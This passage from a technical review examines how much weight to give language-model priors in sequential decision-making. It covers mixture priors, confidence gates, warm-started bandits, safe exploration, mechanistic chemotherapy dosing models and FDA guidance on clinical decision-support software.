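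These results depend on the vague prior used for comparison. The researchers used one with a variance of 1, which was hard to improve on because they drew the true effects from a distribution with a similar variance, 0.36. When they used a vaguer prior with a variance of 4, only the language model's prior as stated did harm.

When the model's prior is good, Zou and Liu find that the mixture keeps 88% of the benefit for diabetes and 92% for New York, where the benefit is the best improvement over the vague prior by any method using a language model. For diabetes, however, the mixture's error of 0.850 was barely lower than the 0.852 achieved without a language model, using a prior centred on zero with its width set by the data. In New York, the mixture kept about 86% of the best improvement over that same kind of prior. On the partly simulated California data, the improvement was too small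 to estimate the share reliably.

A high weight in the mixture shows only that the model explains the data better than the alternative does, so the model can still be wrong. Zou and Liu took the diabetes prior and reversed the signs of the four largest effects. The average weight on the language model's component stayed at 98%, while the error rose from 0.847 to 0.906. The vague prior had an even higher error, 0.989, probably because it was much too wide. The two-part mixture in the clinic has the same weakness, as it moves towards the unrevised prior at an accuracy of 50%.

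Another test resembles the hospital's reordered list of doses. The columns in a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings are named only X1 to X8, so the models had to rely on the descriptions. When Zou and Liu attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, the prior as stated was up to 53% worse than the vague prior. Setting the width from the data limited this to 8.6%, and the mixture limited it to 7.9%.

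Asking the model again does not replace these protections. The errors in the stated means were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Someone who treats such answers as independent evidence will become more and more confident in the same mistake.

### A gate that accepts or rejects the prior

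Zou and Liu also tried a gate that uses the model's prior either fully or not at all, instead of weighting it gradually. The gate first estimates the effects from the data with the vague prior, then uses the model's prior if the model's means are closer to these estimates than zero is.

The gate worked well on the problems the researchers used to design it, and it rejected the stress test's misleading priors 91% of the time. They then tested the rule, unchanged, on new datasets selected by a written procedure with no human choice. With 20 training cases, the model's prior beat the best prior without a language model on six of 18 problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It was 8.8% to 57% worse on four and made little difference on the other eight.

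On an air quality dataset, the gate accepted the prior every time, although the prior was 9% worse than the vague one. Two features almost determine the outcome in this dataset, so the true effects are large and even a poor guess can be closer to them than zero is. The gate's worst mistake was rejecting a helpful prior on a dataset called BNG-pharynx. It did so in 97.5% of trials, although using the prior would have reduced the error by 12.6% compared with the vague one. The resulting error was 13.9% higher than the best policy's in the comparison.

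The corresponding maximum for the mixture was 7.5%. Zou and Liu therefore prefer the mixture, and the evidence supports that choice. However, the comparison behind the 7.5% leaves out priors centred on zero with a width set by the data. The published figures imply that the mixture was about 9% worse than such a prior on one synthetic dataset. Someone with enough data to set a width should include a prior of this kind among the mixture's components.

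### Counting the prior as observations

A decision-maker can also limit a prior's influence by setting the number of observations it is equivalent to, as with the counts in the Beta distributions described earlier.

In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) tested different strengths of the prior in a program that chooses which of three language models answers each request. The prior came from earlier records of how well the three models had answered, not from a language model's opinion. At a strength of 100, the prior for each model counts as much as 100 observed answers. The inverted prior swapped the records of the best and worst models, so the program began by sending requests to the worst one.

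The table shows the median regret over 1,824 requests in 20 runs. Without a prior, it was 78.2.

| Strength of the prior | Accurate prior | Inverted prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| 100 observations | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| 1,000 observations | 55.5 | 106.9 |

A strong prior helps more when it is right and hurts more when it is wrong. If a decision-maker considers only these two possibilities and treats the medians as averages, starting without a prior is better at a strength of 1,000 when the chance of inversion is above about 44%. At a strength of 100, the threshold is 58%. At a strength of 10, there is no threshold because the inverted prior does no worse than no prior.

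By the same calculation, a strength of 1,000 has the lowest expected regret of the three if the chance of inversion is below about 25%, and a strength of 10 has the lowest above that. A strength of 100 is never the best, although Taberner-Miller recommends it as a safe default for priors from a different kind of request.

Priors with less extreme errors, based only on mathematics questions or only on general knowledge questions, still reduced the median regret at every strength. A prior from 1,680 representative requests did as well as one from about 8,400, so having representative records matters more than having many. Results also varied much more from run to run without a prior, with a standard deviation of 24.8 compared with at most 4.9 for any of the priors, including the inverted one.

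The comparison slightly mixes the effect of the prior with the effect of exploration, because the program explored more when it had no prior. The program also had built-in protection against a bad prior, because each new request reduced the weight of all earlier information by 0.3%. After 1,000 requests, the prior kept only about 5% of its original weight. New evidence matched the weight of a prior worth 1,164 observations after 500 requests. Without this discounting, that would have taken 1,164 requests, and an inverted prior could have done harm for longer.

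A clinic with twelve cycles per patient has far less data for correcting the prior. If it counts the prior as 1,000 observations, a single patient's outcomes will hardly change the estimate. Even if it counts the prior as 10 observations, the prior still has almost half of the total weight at the end of treatment. The clinic can correct the prior much further only if it pools outcomes from many patients.

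### Weights that follow the model's errors

*ParetoBandit* fixes the starting strength in advance. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* instead adjusts the weight according to how well the language model has been predicting. Before each outcome, the model predicts the reward of the chosen option. After the outcome, the method updates E, a running average of the squared prediction errors. It then asks the model to predict the rewards of the options that the learner did not choose, and enters each prediction as a fraction of a real observation:

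w = λ exp(−ηE)

λ is the maximum weight, and η determines how quickly errors reduce it. The researchers used λ = 0.3 and η = 10. If E is 0.06, each prediction counts as about 0.16 of an observation (0.3 × 0.55).

In a test of the gate on news recommendation, the learner chose one of five articles and earned a point if the reader clicked it. Over 100 rounds, the learner without a language model had a regret of 32. A constant weight of 0.1 on GPT-4o mini's predictions reduced this to 26, but the gated weight gave 33.

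The formula doesn't support the paper's explanation that the gate was too strict and reduced the weight to less than 0.02. The average squared error settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a weight between 0.13 and 0.18, higher than the constant weight that worked better. The weight would fall below 0.02 only if the average squared error exceeded 0.27. Since each figure comes from a single run, the difference between 26 and 33 could also be due to chance.

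A more basic problem with the gate is that the size of a prediction error is a poor measure of information. Only about 38% of rounds contained an article that the reader would click, so the reported regrets imply that readers clicked the chosen article in roughly 5 to 12 rounds out of 100. A model with no information about the readers that always predicted this average rate would have a squared error between about 0.05 and 0.11, and could pass the gate as easily as GPT-4o mini did.

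In the clinic, the gate could give an excellent model almost no weight. If the best dose succeeds 60% of the time, even a perfect forecast of 60% has an average squared error of 0.24, because individual outcomes are uncertain. At that error, the same settings reduce the model's weight to 0.03. A clinic should therefore compare the model's error with that of a simple baseline, such as the average success rate, before deciding how much weight to give the model.

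The gate also checks only the options the learner chooses. At a constant weight of 0.1, an option the learner doesn't choose for 100 rounds accumulates ten observations' worth of the model's predictions, and no outcome tests them. If the model underestimates that option, its predictions help keep the learner from choosing it. Zou and Liu's correlations suggest that repeated predictions tend to repeat the same error, so the 100 predictions deserve less weight than ten separate observations.

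Language model predictions were harmful in a second test, in which a learner had to decide whether to eat mushrooms based on coded descriptions. Regret over 100 rounds rose from 265 to 295 with a standard prompt and to 365 with a longer one. But the researchers tested the gate only where the predictions were already fairly harmless, not on this task.

### Choosing the weight by results

It is better to judge the weight given to prior information by how good the resulting decisions would have been. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) develops this approach for learners that begin with labelled examples from one source and then learn from outcomes in another. Their method is an early example of choosing the weight during learning.

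Simply adding the two kinds of data together can fail. Suppose the starting examples make the first of two options look slightly better, when the second is actually slightly better. With enough starting examples, a standard learner becomes so sure of the first option that it doesn't try the second for a very long time. If the misleading difference is Δ, the delay can grow as fast as exp(1/Δ) rounds. A learner that ignored the starting examples would have much less regret.

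The method, ARRoW-CB, tries several weights between "use only the starting examples" and "use only the new outcomes". For each weight, it trains a decision rule on the combined data. After every round, it estimates how well each rule would have done on the outcomes so far and follows the one with the best record. To make this estimate fair, it sometimes chooses an option at random and gives more weight to outcomes of choices it rarely makes.

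If the candidate weights include zero, which means ignoring the starting examples, the guaranteed regret is about the same as for a learner without those examples. Choosing among the weights adds regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and eight were enough in the experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARRoW-CB on 524 classification datasets. When the starting examples were correct, a rule trained on them alone, with no exploration, did best. When every correct label was replaced with the next one on the list, the learner that ignored the starting examples did best, and ARRoW-CB was slightly worse. But when only a quarter of the labels were replaced this way, ARRoW-CB beat all the alternatives. Its advantage is therefore greatest when a decision-maker doesn't know in advance whether the prior is good.

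This protection requires random choices. In the main experiments, the method chose at random 1.25% of the time. At that rate, with eight possible doses, a dose that the clinic's current rule never recommends would go to only one patient in 640, so the clinic would learn about it very slowly. Raising the random share to 10% reduced the disadvantage under completely wrong labels, but a clinic would then have to give one patient in ten a random dose, which would be hard to justify.

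### A conservative rule as a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for limiting the harm from exploration itself. SOOPER combines a rule that seeks high rewards with a conservative rule that the designers believe to be safe. The conservative rule can come from a simulator or earlier data.

Before each action, the method adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative rule. If the total is below a fixed budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the conservative rule immediately. Suppose the budget is 10 units of harm and a patient has already suffered 6. An action with a pessimistic estimate of 3 is acceptable, while one with an estimate of 5 triggers the fallback. (The full method also discounts later harm.)

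The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty wherever the method's model of the environment is uncertain. As more data arrive, the uncertainty shrinks and the method can use the ambitious rule more often. If the ambitious rule was good from the start, the method loses the reward it would have earned by using that rule sooner.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays within the budget throughout learning. They assume that the conservative rule is safe in every environment the designers initially consider possible, and that the real environment is one of these. A change of population can break both assumptions.

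A clinic that doesn't test for the dangerous DPYD variants described earlier has no safe fallback for 5-FU in the sense of the proof, even though doctors' long experience with standard dosing makes it look like a natural one. Using the language model's own recommendations as the conservative rule would be even worse, because their reliability is what is in doubt.

The budget also limits the average harm over all starting conditions. Suppose severe toxicity counts as 1 unit and the budget is 0.05. If a rule causes severe toxicity in every member of a group that makes up 2% of patients, and in no one else, its average harm is 0.02 and it passes. A clinic would need a separate budget for each at-risk group, but it can't set one for a group it can't identify.

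### What each method needs

| Method | Outcomes needed | Trusted fallback needed | Cost if the prior is good | What happens without outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a fixed weight | No | No | 0.29 nats per patient for the clinic's half-and-half mixture | It works as before |
| Mixture with a learned weight | Yes | No | At most 0.69 nats in total for two equally weighted components | The weight never changes |
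| Prior width set by the data | Yes | No | Up to 2.5% higher error where the prior helped in Zou and Liu's regressions | There is nothing to set the width |
| Prior worth a fixed number of observations | Yes | No | Median regret of 65.2 at strength 10, against 55.5 at strength 1,000 | The prior's estimates stand, whatever its strength |
| Weight based on prediction errors | Yes | No | Unclear from a single run | The weight stays at its maximum |
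| Weight chosen by results | Yes, with some random choices | No | Random choices and a small cost for comparing weights | All weights have the same record |
| Conservative rule in reserve | Yes, to learn and to track harm | Yes | Reward lost while the method is still uncertain | The clinic can use the conservative rule for everyone |

The methods that learn a weight can't protect a clinic that never sees an outcome. In the mixture formula, p₁ and p₀ are both 1 if the clinic observes nothing, so w′ equals w. The error-based gate is worse because it starts with an average error of zero, the same as after a long series of perfect predictions, and therefore gives the language model as much weight as it can.

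Without outcomes, the clinic has to choose the weight by judgement. If it is confident that accuracy lies between 50% and 85%, it can treat each recommendation as 68% reliable. It then loses at most 0.073 nats per patient compared with knowing the true accuracy, whereas it can lose 0.337 with the unrevised prior. But if the model is no better than chance, the usable information is −0.68 nats, and the clinic cannot check whether its lower limit of 50% was right.

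## When the prior is the only basis for a safety-critical decision

Some decisions leave no time to learn from outcomes. If the first dose of a drug can kill a patient, the clinic has to choose it using only what it knows beforehand. Shufaro and colleagues argue that a language model is too unreliable to be the only prior for such decisions. They prefer a mechanistic prior, computed from equations for how the body clears the drug.

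### The argument for mechanistic priors

An individual patient always differs from the cohort behind a prior. By Proposition 3, a shift can halve the prior information without any sign in the training data. But a clinic can recheck a mechanistic model's prior after a shift, because it can measure the model's inputs again on any cohort. Shufaro and colleagues add that physical limits often keep equations informative, while a calibrated language model might fail for part of the population and still appear to provide more information.

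The point about individual patients applies to every prior. The clinic's figure of 85% already allows for differences between patients, because it is an average over many of them. If a single patient is treated as a population, only one dose is best, so the entropy of the best dose is zero and no recommendation can carry information about it, whether it comes from equations or from a language model. It is more useful to ask whether the patient belongs to a group for which the recommendations are less reliable.

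Proposition 3 doesn't favour mechanistic priors either. Shufaro and colleagues ran no language model, so they have no evidence that a language model's prior loses more information than a mechanistic one under the same shift. Their case therefore depends on whether a clinic can recheck a mechanistic prior in practice. Their simulation also shows the effect of getting that prior wrong.

### The simulated chemotherapy study

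The simulated patients follow a two-compartment model, in which 5-FU moves between blood and tissue and the body clears it less efficiently at high concentrations. The dosing model is deliberately simpler, with one compartment and clearance that doesn't depend on concentration. Shufaro and colleagues fitted the dosing model to 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on 10,000 others.

In the first cycle, which doesn't count towards the results, every patient receives the standard dose for their body surface area and gives one blood sample 40 hours into the infusion. The dosing model uses the sample to estimate how fast the patient clears the drug. It then recommends whichever of the eight doses is most likely to bring exposure into the target window.

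Eleven scored cycles follow. Regret is the expected number of cycles inside the window that a patient loses compared with always receiving the best dose. The best dose reaches the window in 62% of cycles and the standard dose in 35%, so standard dosing has a regret of about 0.27 per cycle, or 2.97 over all eleven.

The hybrid policy uses Thompson sampling, starting from the probabilities that the calibration study gives each dose after a given recommendation. Its only feedback is whether each cycle was inside the window. To test the effect of miscalibration, the researchers refitted the dosing model on only the slowest- or fastest-clearing fifth of the study patients. The table shows regret over the eleven cycles.

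| Policy | What it observes in the scored cycles | Correct calibration | Clearance 41% too low | Clearance 67% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dosing | Nothing | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Thompson sampling without a prior | Inside the window or not | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Mechanistic recommendation alone | Nothing | 1.83 | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Hybrid | Inside the window or not | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
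| Dosing model, refitted every cycle | Drug concentration in the blood | 0.73 | 4.02 | 3.81 |

With correct calibration, the hybrid's regret is 1.79 times lower than that of standard dosing and 1.85 times lower than that of the learner without a prior. The hybrid keeps about 5.2 of 11 cycles inside the window, compared with 3.9 for standard dosing and 6.9 for the best dose.

The factor of 1.85 overstates the value of the prior because the hybrid has a second table from the calibration study. This table gives the success rate of every dose for patients with a given best dose, so the hybrid can update its estimates for the other doses after a failure at one. The learner without a prior has no such table and must learn about each dose separately.

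The researchers also varied the precision of the blood test. The hybrid's regret fell almost in a straight line, from 1.99 when the recommendation carried 0.18 nats of information to 1.36 when it carried 0.63. Extending that line to zero nats gives a regret of about 2.24, still well below the 3.07 of the learner without a prior. By this estimate, the recommendation accounts for only about two fifths of the hybrid's advantage over that learner.

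Comparing the recommendation alone with standard dosing is cleaner, because neither uses the tables. The recommendation's regret is lower by a factor of 1.62, but only the recommendation uses the blood sample. Before the sample, the dosing equations recommended the same dose to everybody, so their prior information was zero. The study therefore measures the value of the equations and a blood sample together. It doesn't show how well a language model would do with the same sample.

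### The ceiling and the critical bias

With the blood sample, the recommendation carried 0.42 nats. Shufaro and colleagues compare this with a ceiling that a clinic could calculate before treating anyone. For a single measurement, the ceiling is

C = ½ ln [ 1 + σ² / (Lβ)² ],

or the entropy of the best dose if that is smaller. Here σ is how much the measured quantity varies between patients, on a logarithmic scale. The bias β is the typical error in the model's predicted success rates. It gives more weight to doses that are often best and ignores any error that all doses share, because such an error doesn't change the recommendation. L converts an error in success rates into the smallest error in the measurement that could accompany it.

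The recommendation depends on the patient only through the measurement, so it can't carry more information about the patient than the measurement does. If the measurement noise is normally distributed, the measurement carries at most ½ log(1 + signal variance / noise variance). The noise variance is at least (Lβ)², so substituting (Lβ)² for it gives a valid upper limit.

A published study of 5-FU gives a between-patient variance of 0.10, and its measurement error converts to a standard deviation of about 0.165. The ceiling is then ½ ln(1 + 0.10/0.165²), or 0.77 nats. Other ways of converting the published error give 0.91 or 0.96 nats.

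The comparison between 0.42 and 0.77 is misleading because the published error is for three blood samples and the simulation took only one. With the simulation's values, the formula gives a maximum of 0.93 nats. Using the single sample's actual noise lowers that maximum to 0.51, so the recommendation captured more than four fifths of the information the sample could provide.

The critical bias is the value of β at which the ceiling becomes too low for a chosen goal. Reducing the number of rounds needed by a factor s takes at least (1 − 1/s)H(B) nats, where H(B) is the entropy of the best dose. Setting the ceiling equal to this amount gives

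β_crit = (σ/L) / √( exp [ 2(1 − 1/s) H(B) ] − 1 ).

Saving one cycle in twelve means that s is 12/11 and the prior must supply a twelfth of the entropy, or 0.17 nats. The critical bias is 0.49 with the published values and 0.81 in the simulation. A model with a bias above the critical value can't carry enough information, and a model with a bias below it may not either.

Even the worst calibration in the simulation passed this test easily, with a bias of 0.30. But following the recommendation alone did worse than standard dosing once the bias exceeded about 0.28, so a clinic that treated a pass as permission to follow the recommendations would have harmed its patients on average.

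### The kind of prior or the reliance on it

The worst miscalibration reduced the prior information by only about 27%, from 0.42 to 0.31 nats, but roughly doubled the regret of following the recommendation. Most of the information remained, and the policy used it incorrectly, as with the reordered list of doses described earlier. For example, a model that underestimates everyone's clearance recommends doses that are consistently too low, and someone who knew this could correct for it.

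The hybrid has such a correction because its starting probabilities come from study patients who received recommendations from the same miscalibrated model. If the model recommends dose 2 for patients who mostly need dose 5, the hybrid starts with most of the probability on dose 5. This helps when few outcomes are available. In a three-cycle course with clearance set 30% too low, the hybrid's regret was 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the recommendation alone and 0.81 for standard dosing.

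The hybrid's good results therefore don't show that it could withstand a conditional shift. The mix of patients in the test differed from the mix used to build the table, but the dosing model made the same systematic error for both groups. After a change like the one in the running example, the table would be wrong. The hybrid would then start from an unrevised prior and have the burn-in problem described earlier.

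Learning from outcomes is also not enough by itself. The policy that refits the dosing model every cycle receives the most detailed feedback. It has the lowest regret in the table when the calibration is right, but the highest when the calibration is wrong, because it then converts every blood concentration into a clearance using the same wrong scale, and new data repeat the error. The hybrid instead learns whether exposure was inside the window, a result that doesn't depend on the dosing model.

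The same equations gave both the best and the worst results, depending on the calibration and on how the policy used them. This suggests that the main danger is relying on a prior, whatever its source, without independent evidence. A robust mixture reduces that reliance from the start, but outcomes are still needed to tell whether the prior is good.

Relying on the recommendation alone can still be the better choice. With a correctly calibrated model and only three cycles, this approach had a regret of 0.50, compared with 0.61 for the hybrid. The hybrid keeps trying other doses and chooses the recommended one only 36% of the time in the first scored cycle. If the model is either correctly calibrated or has clearance set 30% too low, relying on the recommendation alone has lower expected regret as long as the chance of that error is below about 46%.

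This calculation, like the simulation, counts a dose that is too high the same as one that is too low, although overexposure causes the severe toxicity. Overestimating clearance leads to overdoses, yet it has a lower regret in the table than underestimating it. A clinic concerned with safety could reasonably rank overestimation as the worse error.

### Checking a mechanistic prior after a shift

Shufaro and colleagues accept that distribution shift can affect a mechanistic prior, but say its advantage is that it can be audited. A clinic can re-estimate σ and β on any cohort and recalculate the ceiling.

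In practice, the bias is hard to measure because medical records lack the outcomes of doses a patient did not receive. Without a reference model to supply those outcomes, a clinic can calculate only the ceiling based on measurement noise. That ceiling doesn't depend on the dosing model, so it was 0.51 nats for all nine calibrations tested and would have stayed the same while the regret of following the recommendation doubled.

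Even a correct ceiling can only rule a prior out; it can't show that the prior still carries information. To show that, the clinic needs patients whose best dose it knows, and testing a language model's prior likewise requires cases with known answers. In the running example, about 14 patients with known best doses were enough to detect the shift.

Equations have the practical advantage of predicting quantities a clinic can observe. In the simulation, setting clearance 41% too low would make predicted exposure about 69% too high. With the simulated noise, blood samples from about ten patients should reveal an error of that size, even if nobody knows the patients' best doses. A recommendation that gives only a dose can't be checked this way. A clinic could also ask a language model to predict the blood concentration and score that prediction in the same way, but the study doesn't test this.

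### When the input leaves out the deciding fact

A prior can also fail because it lacks a fact the decision depends on. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studies language models that judge whether an industrial machine should carry out a typed command. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe unless something interrupts the light curtain, a beam that detects people.

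A model that sees only the command receives the same text in both situations, so it gets one of the two right if it always gives the same answer, and one right on average if it answers at random. When both situations are equally common, the correct verdict has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the model's answer carries none of that information. This is also true of larger or better calibrated models.

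Taukoor and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 15 commands, each paired with one safe and one unsafe machine state. A model got a pair right only if it judged both states correctly. With the command alone, no model got more than one pair right, and adding the safety rules didn't help. When the prompt also gave the machine's current state, Mistral Small 24B got 13 pairs right, Qwen 2.5 14B got 11, Mistral 7B got four and Llama 3.1 8B got none. Newer models would probably do better when given the state, but they would do just as badly without it.

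Accuracy can hide the fact that a model's prior doesn't distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. Without the state, Mistral 7B allowed every command and Mistral Small denied every one. Because the full test had 33 unsafe cases and 17 safe ones, Mistral 7B scored 34% and Mistral Small 66%. If the proportions were reversed, their scores would swap. Someone who monitored only accuracy would think that one prior had become much better and the other much worse, when neither had changed.

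This limit applies to mechanistic priors too. The dosing equations had zero information before the blood sample for the same reason. Neither equations nor a language model can identify a patient with a dangerous DPYD variant if nothing in the input depends on the variant. Taukoor and colleagues recommend that such interfaces let a model defer to a safety check that has the current state. A clinic could likewise require a test result before it accepts any recommended dose.

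### When the information comes too late

Sometimes the only way to learn a missing fact is to take an action that is already dangerous. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) analyses controllers that must stay safe while they learn, and defines commitment as the first action after which the controller could no longer stay safe if some other plausible description of the system were true. The resulting observation comes too late to justify the action, so the justification must rest on information available before commitment.

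In his example, a controller chooses a power level u in each round for a device that may be healthy or worn. More power earns more reward. On a worn device, each round also uses up θu² of a fixed reserve d, where θ measures the wear. A noisy sensor helps to distinguish the two cases, and higher power makes its reading more informative. Each round supplies (θu)²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is now the sensor's noise. Before commitment, the total of u² can't exceed d/θ, so the total information can't exceed

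θd / (2σ²).

The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so waiting longer doesn't help.

Suppose that θ and σ are both 1, the reserve is 2 and the highest power level is 1. The controller can then gather at most one nat of evidence before commitment. Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy device at full power earns 1,000, while a controller that stays within the worn device's limit earns at most 45. If the controller may damage a worn device no more than once in a million runs, it can exceed that limit in fewer than 10% of runs even when the device is healthy. With a healthy device, it therefore loses on average at least 860 of the possible 1,000. It would need at least about 13 nats of evidence to almost eliminate this loss.

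The simulated chemotherapy study has the same difficulty. The blood sample that makes the dosing equations informative comes 40 hours into a standard dose, and that first dose may be fatal for a patient who can't break down 5-FU. Shufaro and colleagues say that a clinical version would first exclude doses above the limit set by a patient's DPD status, but they don't model this step. A DPYD test before treatment gives information without exposing the patient to the drug, so it is more useful against this danger than a better model applied afterwards.

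Saligrama also describes when a controller can learn safely. It needs an experiment that it can repeat without danger, that keeps supplying information, and that returns the system to a state from which it can continue. In one of his examples, a vehicle learns about its brakes by braking as hard as possible, which is safe and informative. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. A small test dose might serve this purpose in medicine, but only if it is safe for the most vulnerable patient and still produces a measurable response.

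### A diagnostic system that gathers information

The performance of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is evidence against excluding language models from high-stakes medicine. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, a group of 21 doctors correctly diagnosed 19.9% of them, but they had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues.

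MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests before it makes a diagnosis, so its final answer depends on facts about the patient as well as its prior, just as the dosing equations depend on the blood sample. Its results therefore don't show how good its first guess would have been. As described earlier, other language models did poorly at listing possible diagnoses before test results were available.

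The cases came from published records, so neither tests nor wrong diagnoses could harm anyone. Real patients may deteriorate while they wait for a result. Even so, when it could collect evidence, a system built on language models did far better than generalist doctors working without reference materials. For most diagnoses, no equations can supply a prior, so the realistic alternative to a language model is often a doctor's judgement.

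### US rules on relying on a recommendation

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out current US policy. It describes which software the agency regards as exempt from regulation as a medical device. It does not forbid clinicians to rely on the software's recommendation alone.

To be exempt from FDA oversight as a device, software must meet four conditions. It may not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, and its purpose must be to support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

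Urgent decisions fail the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which increases under time pressure. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar factors can escape enforcement, but if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight.

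Naming a single option is also a problem, because the FDA expects exempt software to offer a list. The agency does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't include how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A model that picks one of eight plausible doses would probably not qualify for this exception.

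Some of the FDA's recommendations concern distribution shift directly. The agency wants developers to describe their data so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients, and to report results that show for which groups performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also flag missing inputs, and its recommendations should not omit material information. The developer of a language model could describe the reference population and the accuracy measured in it.

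The same conditions apply to equations, statistical models and AI. Dosing software based on equations would also be a device if clinicians were meant to follow it without reviewing its reasoning. This review protects patients only if the clinician can check the dose against something other than the guideline the model learned it from.
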